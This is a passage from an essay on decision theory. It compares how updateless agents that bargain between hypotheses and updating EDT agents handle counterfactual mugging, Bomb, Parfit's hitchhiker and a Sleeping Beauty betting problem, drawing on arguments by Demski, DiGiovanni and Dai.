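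An agent that treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses refuses an ordinary counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for $100 on tails and gives $10,000 on heads to agents that would have paid on tails. But the agent will pay if a second Omega makes the reverse offer, asking for $100 on heads and giving $10,000 on tails. Paying both Omegas gains $9,900 under each hypothesis, so the negotiators for the two hypotheses agree to it. Demski had suggested in 2024 that an agent might pay a mugger as part of a larger bargain of this kind.

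The same protection works against other disasters. In Bomb, the agent would lose everything by taking Left under the hypothesis that the predictor has erred, so it takes Right. Earth's negotiator won't give up an umbrella for lizards who have nothing to offer Earth. But a very unlikely hypothesis can also block a good deal. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker would mistake a non-payer for a payer. If this is a separate hypothesis, a policy of paying loses $1,000 under it, because an updating agent would have got the ride for nothing. The negotiator for that hypothesis refuses, and the agent probably dies in the desert. A designer could prevent this by putting the driver's successes and mistakes into one hypothesis, but doing the same in Bomb makes the agent take Left.

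Demski considers this theory consistent with UDT. No other policy would help one hypothesis without hurting another, compared with the policy the bargain selects, so a mathematical result guarantees that an ordinary UDT agent would choose the same policy from some prior. He calls this the "fair" prior, as opposed to the agent's "honest" one. The honest prior can lead the agent to ignore a hypothesis completely, even if the evidence later shows that it is true.

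### Updating, but committing when possible

DiGiovanni defends EDT agents that keep updating. His main example is Sleeping Beauty, whom experimenters put to sleep on Sunday after tossing a fair coin. They wake her once if it landed heads, or twice if it landed tails, in which case they make her forget the first waking. They offer her one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes.

| | Heads | Tails |
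|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$15.60 | −$14.70 |
| The bet on waking | −$19.70 | +$5.30, twice |
| Total | −$4.10 | −$4.10 |

Sunday's bet is worth 45 cents on average. Many philosophers think that when Beauty wakes, she should give tails a probability of 2/3, because tails involves twice as many wakings. If she follows EDT, she also reasons that whatever she does now, she does on both wakings. She therefore values the new bet at 2/3 × $10.60 − 1/3 × $19.70 = 50 cents, and accepts it. Each bet looks good to her when she takes it, but together they lose her $4.10 however the coin lands.

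Critics take this as proof that something is wrong with updating in this way, or with EDT. DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only Sunday's bet. If she can't, he says, she has reason on waking to think tails more likely, and what she would have wanted on Sunday is no longer relevant. He cites the philosopher Brian Hedden, who argues that separate people can predictably bring about a bad result together without any of them being irrational, and that the same is true of one person at different times. Arntzenius and colleagues defended Eve in much the same way when they replaced her with a row of advisers.

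DiGiovanni's agent pays Omega if it had a chance to commit beforehand, and refuses if it finds itself in the situation without warning. It takes Right when it sees the bomb, unless it has already bound itself to take Left, and it ignores lizards once it has good evidence that they don't exist. But it misses out on the million dollars in the transparent boxes if it didn't learn about them in time to commit. An updating EDT agent may also want to avoid free information in cases other than the blindfold. In an example of Finnveden's, two agents who each have an even chance of gaining power might both benefit from a deal to look after each other's interests. Once one of them learns that she will gain power, she no longer has a reason to take part.

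DiGiovanni doesn't claim to refute someone who simply believes that the earlier standpoint should govern. Dai tried to show that people may have trouble avoiding that belief. Suppose you resolve today that, if you ever become convinced of updatelessness, you will use the beliefs you have now. Once convinced, you might reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the idea. You might then think that you failed to make it only by accident, and that you could correct this by acting as though you had made it.

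DiGiovanni sees no mistake to correct, since the fifteen-year-old's standpoint is no longer his. Dai isn't sure who is right, because he thinks people are moved by philosophical ideas rather than by a fixed decision theory that could settle the matter. His story shows that someone might choose to return to an earlier standpoint, but the original argument was that any rational agent would gain by becoming updateless. Judged by your present beliefs, you generally gain nothing by honouring a resolution that you never made and nobody predicted.
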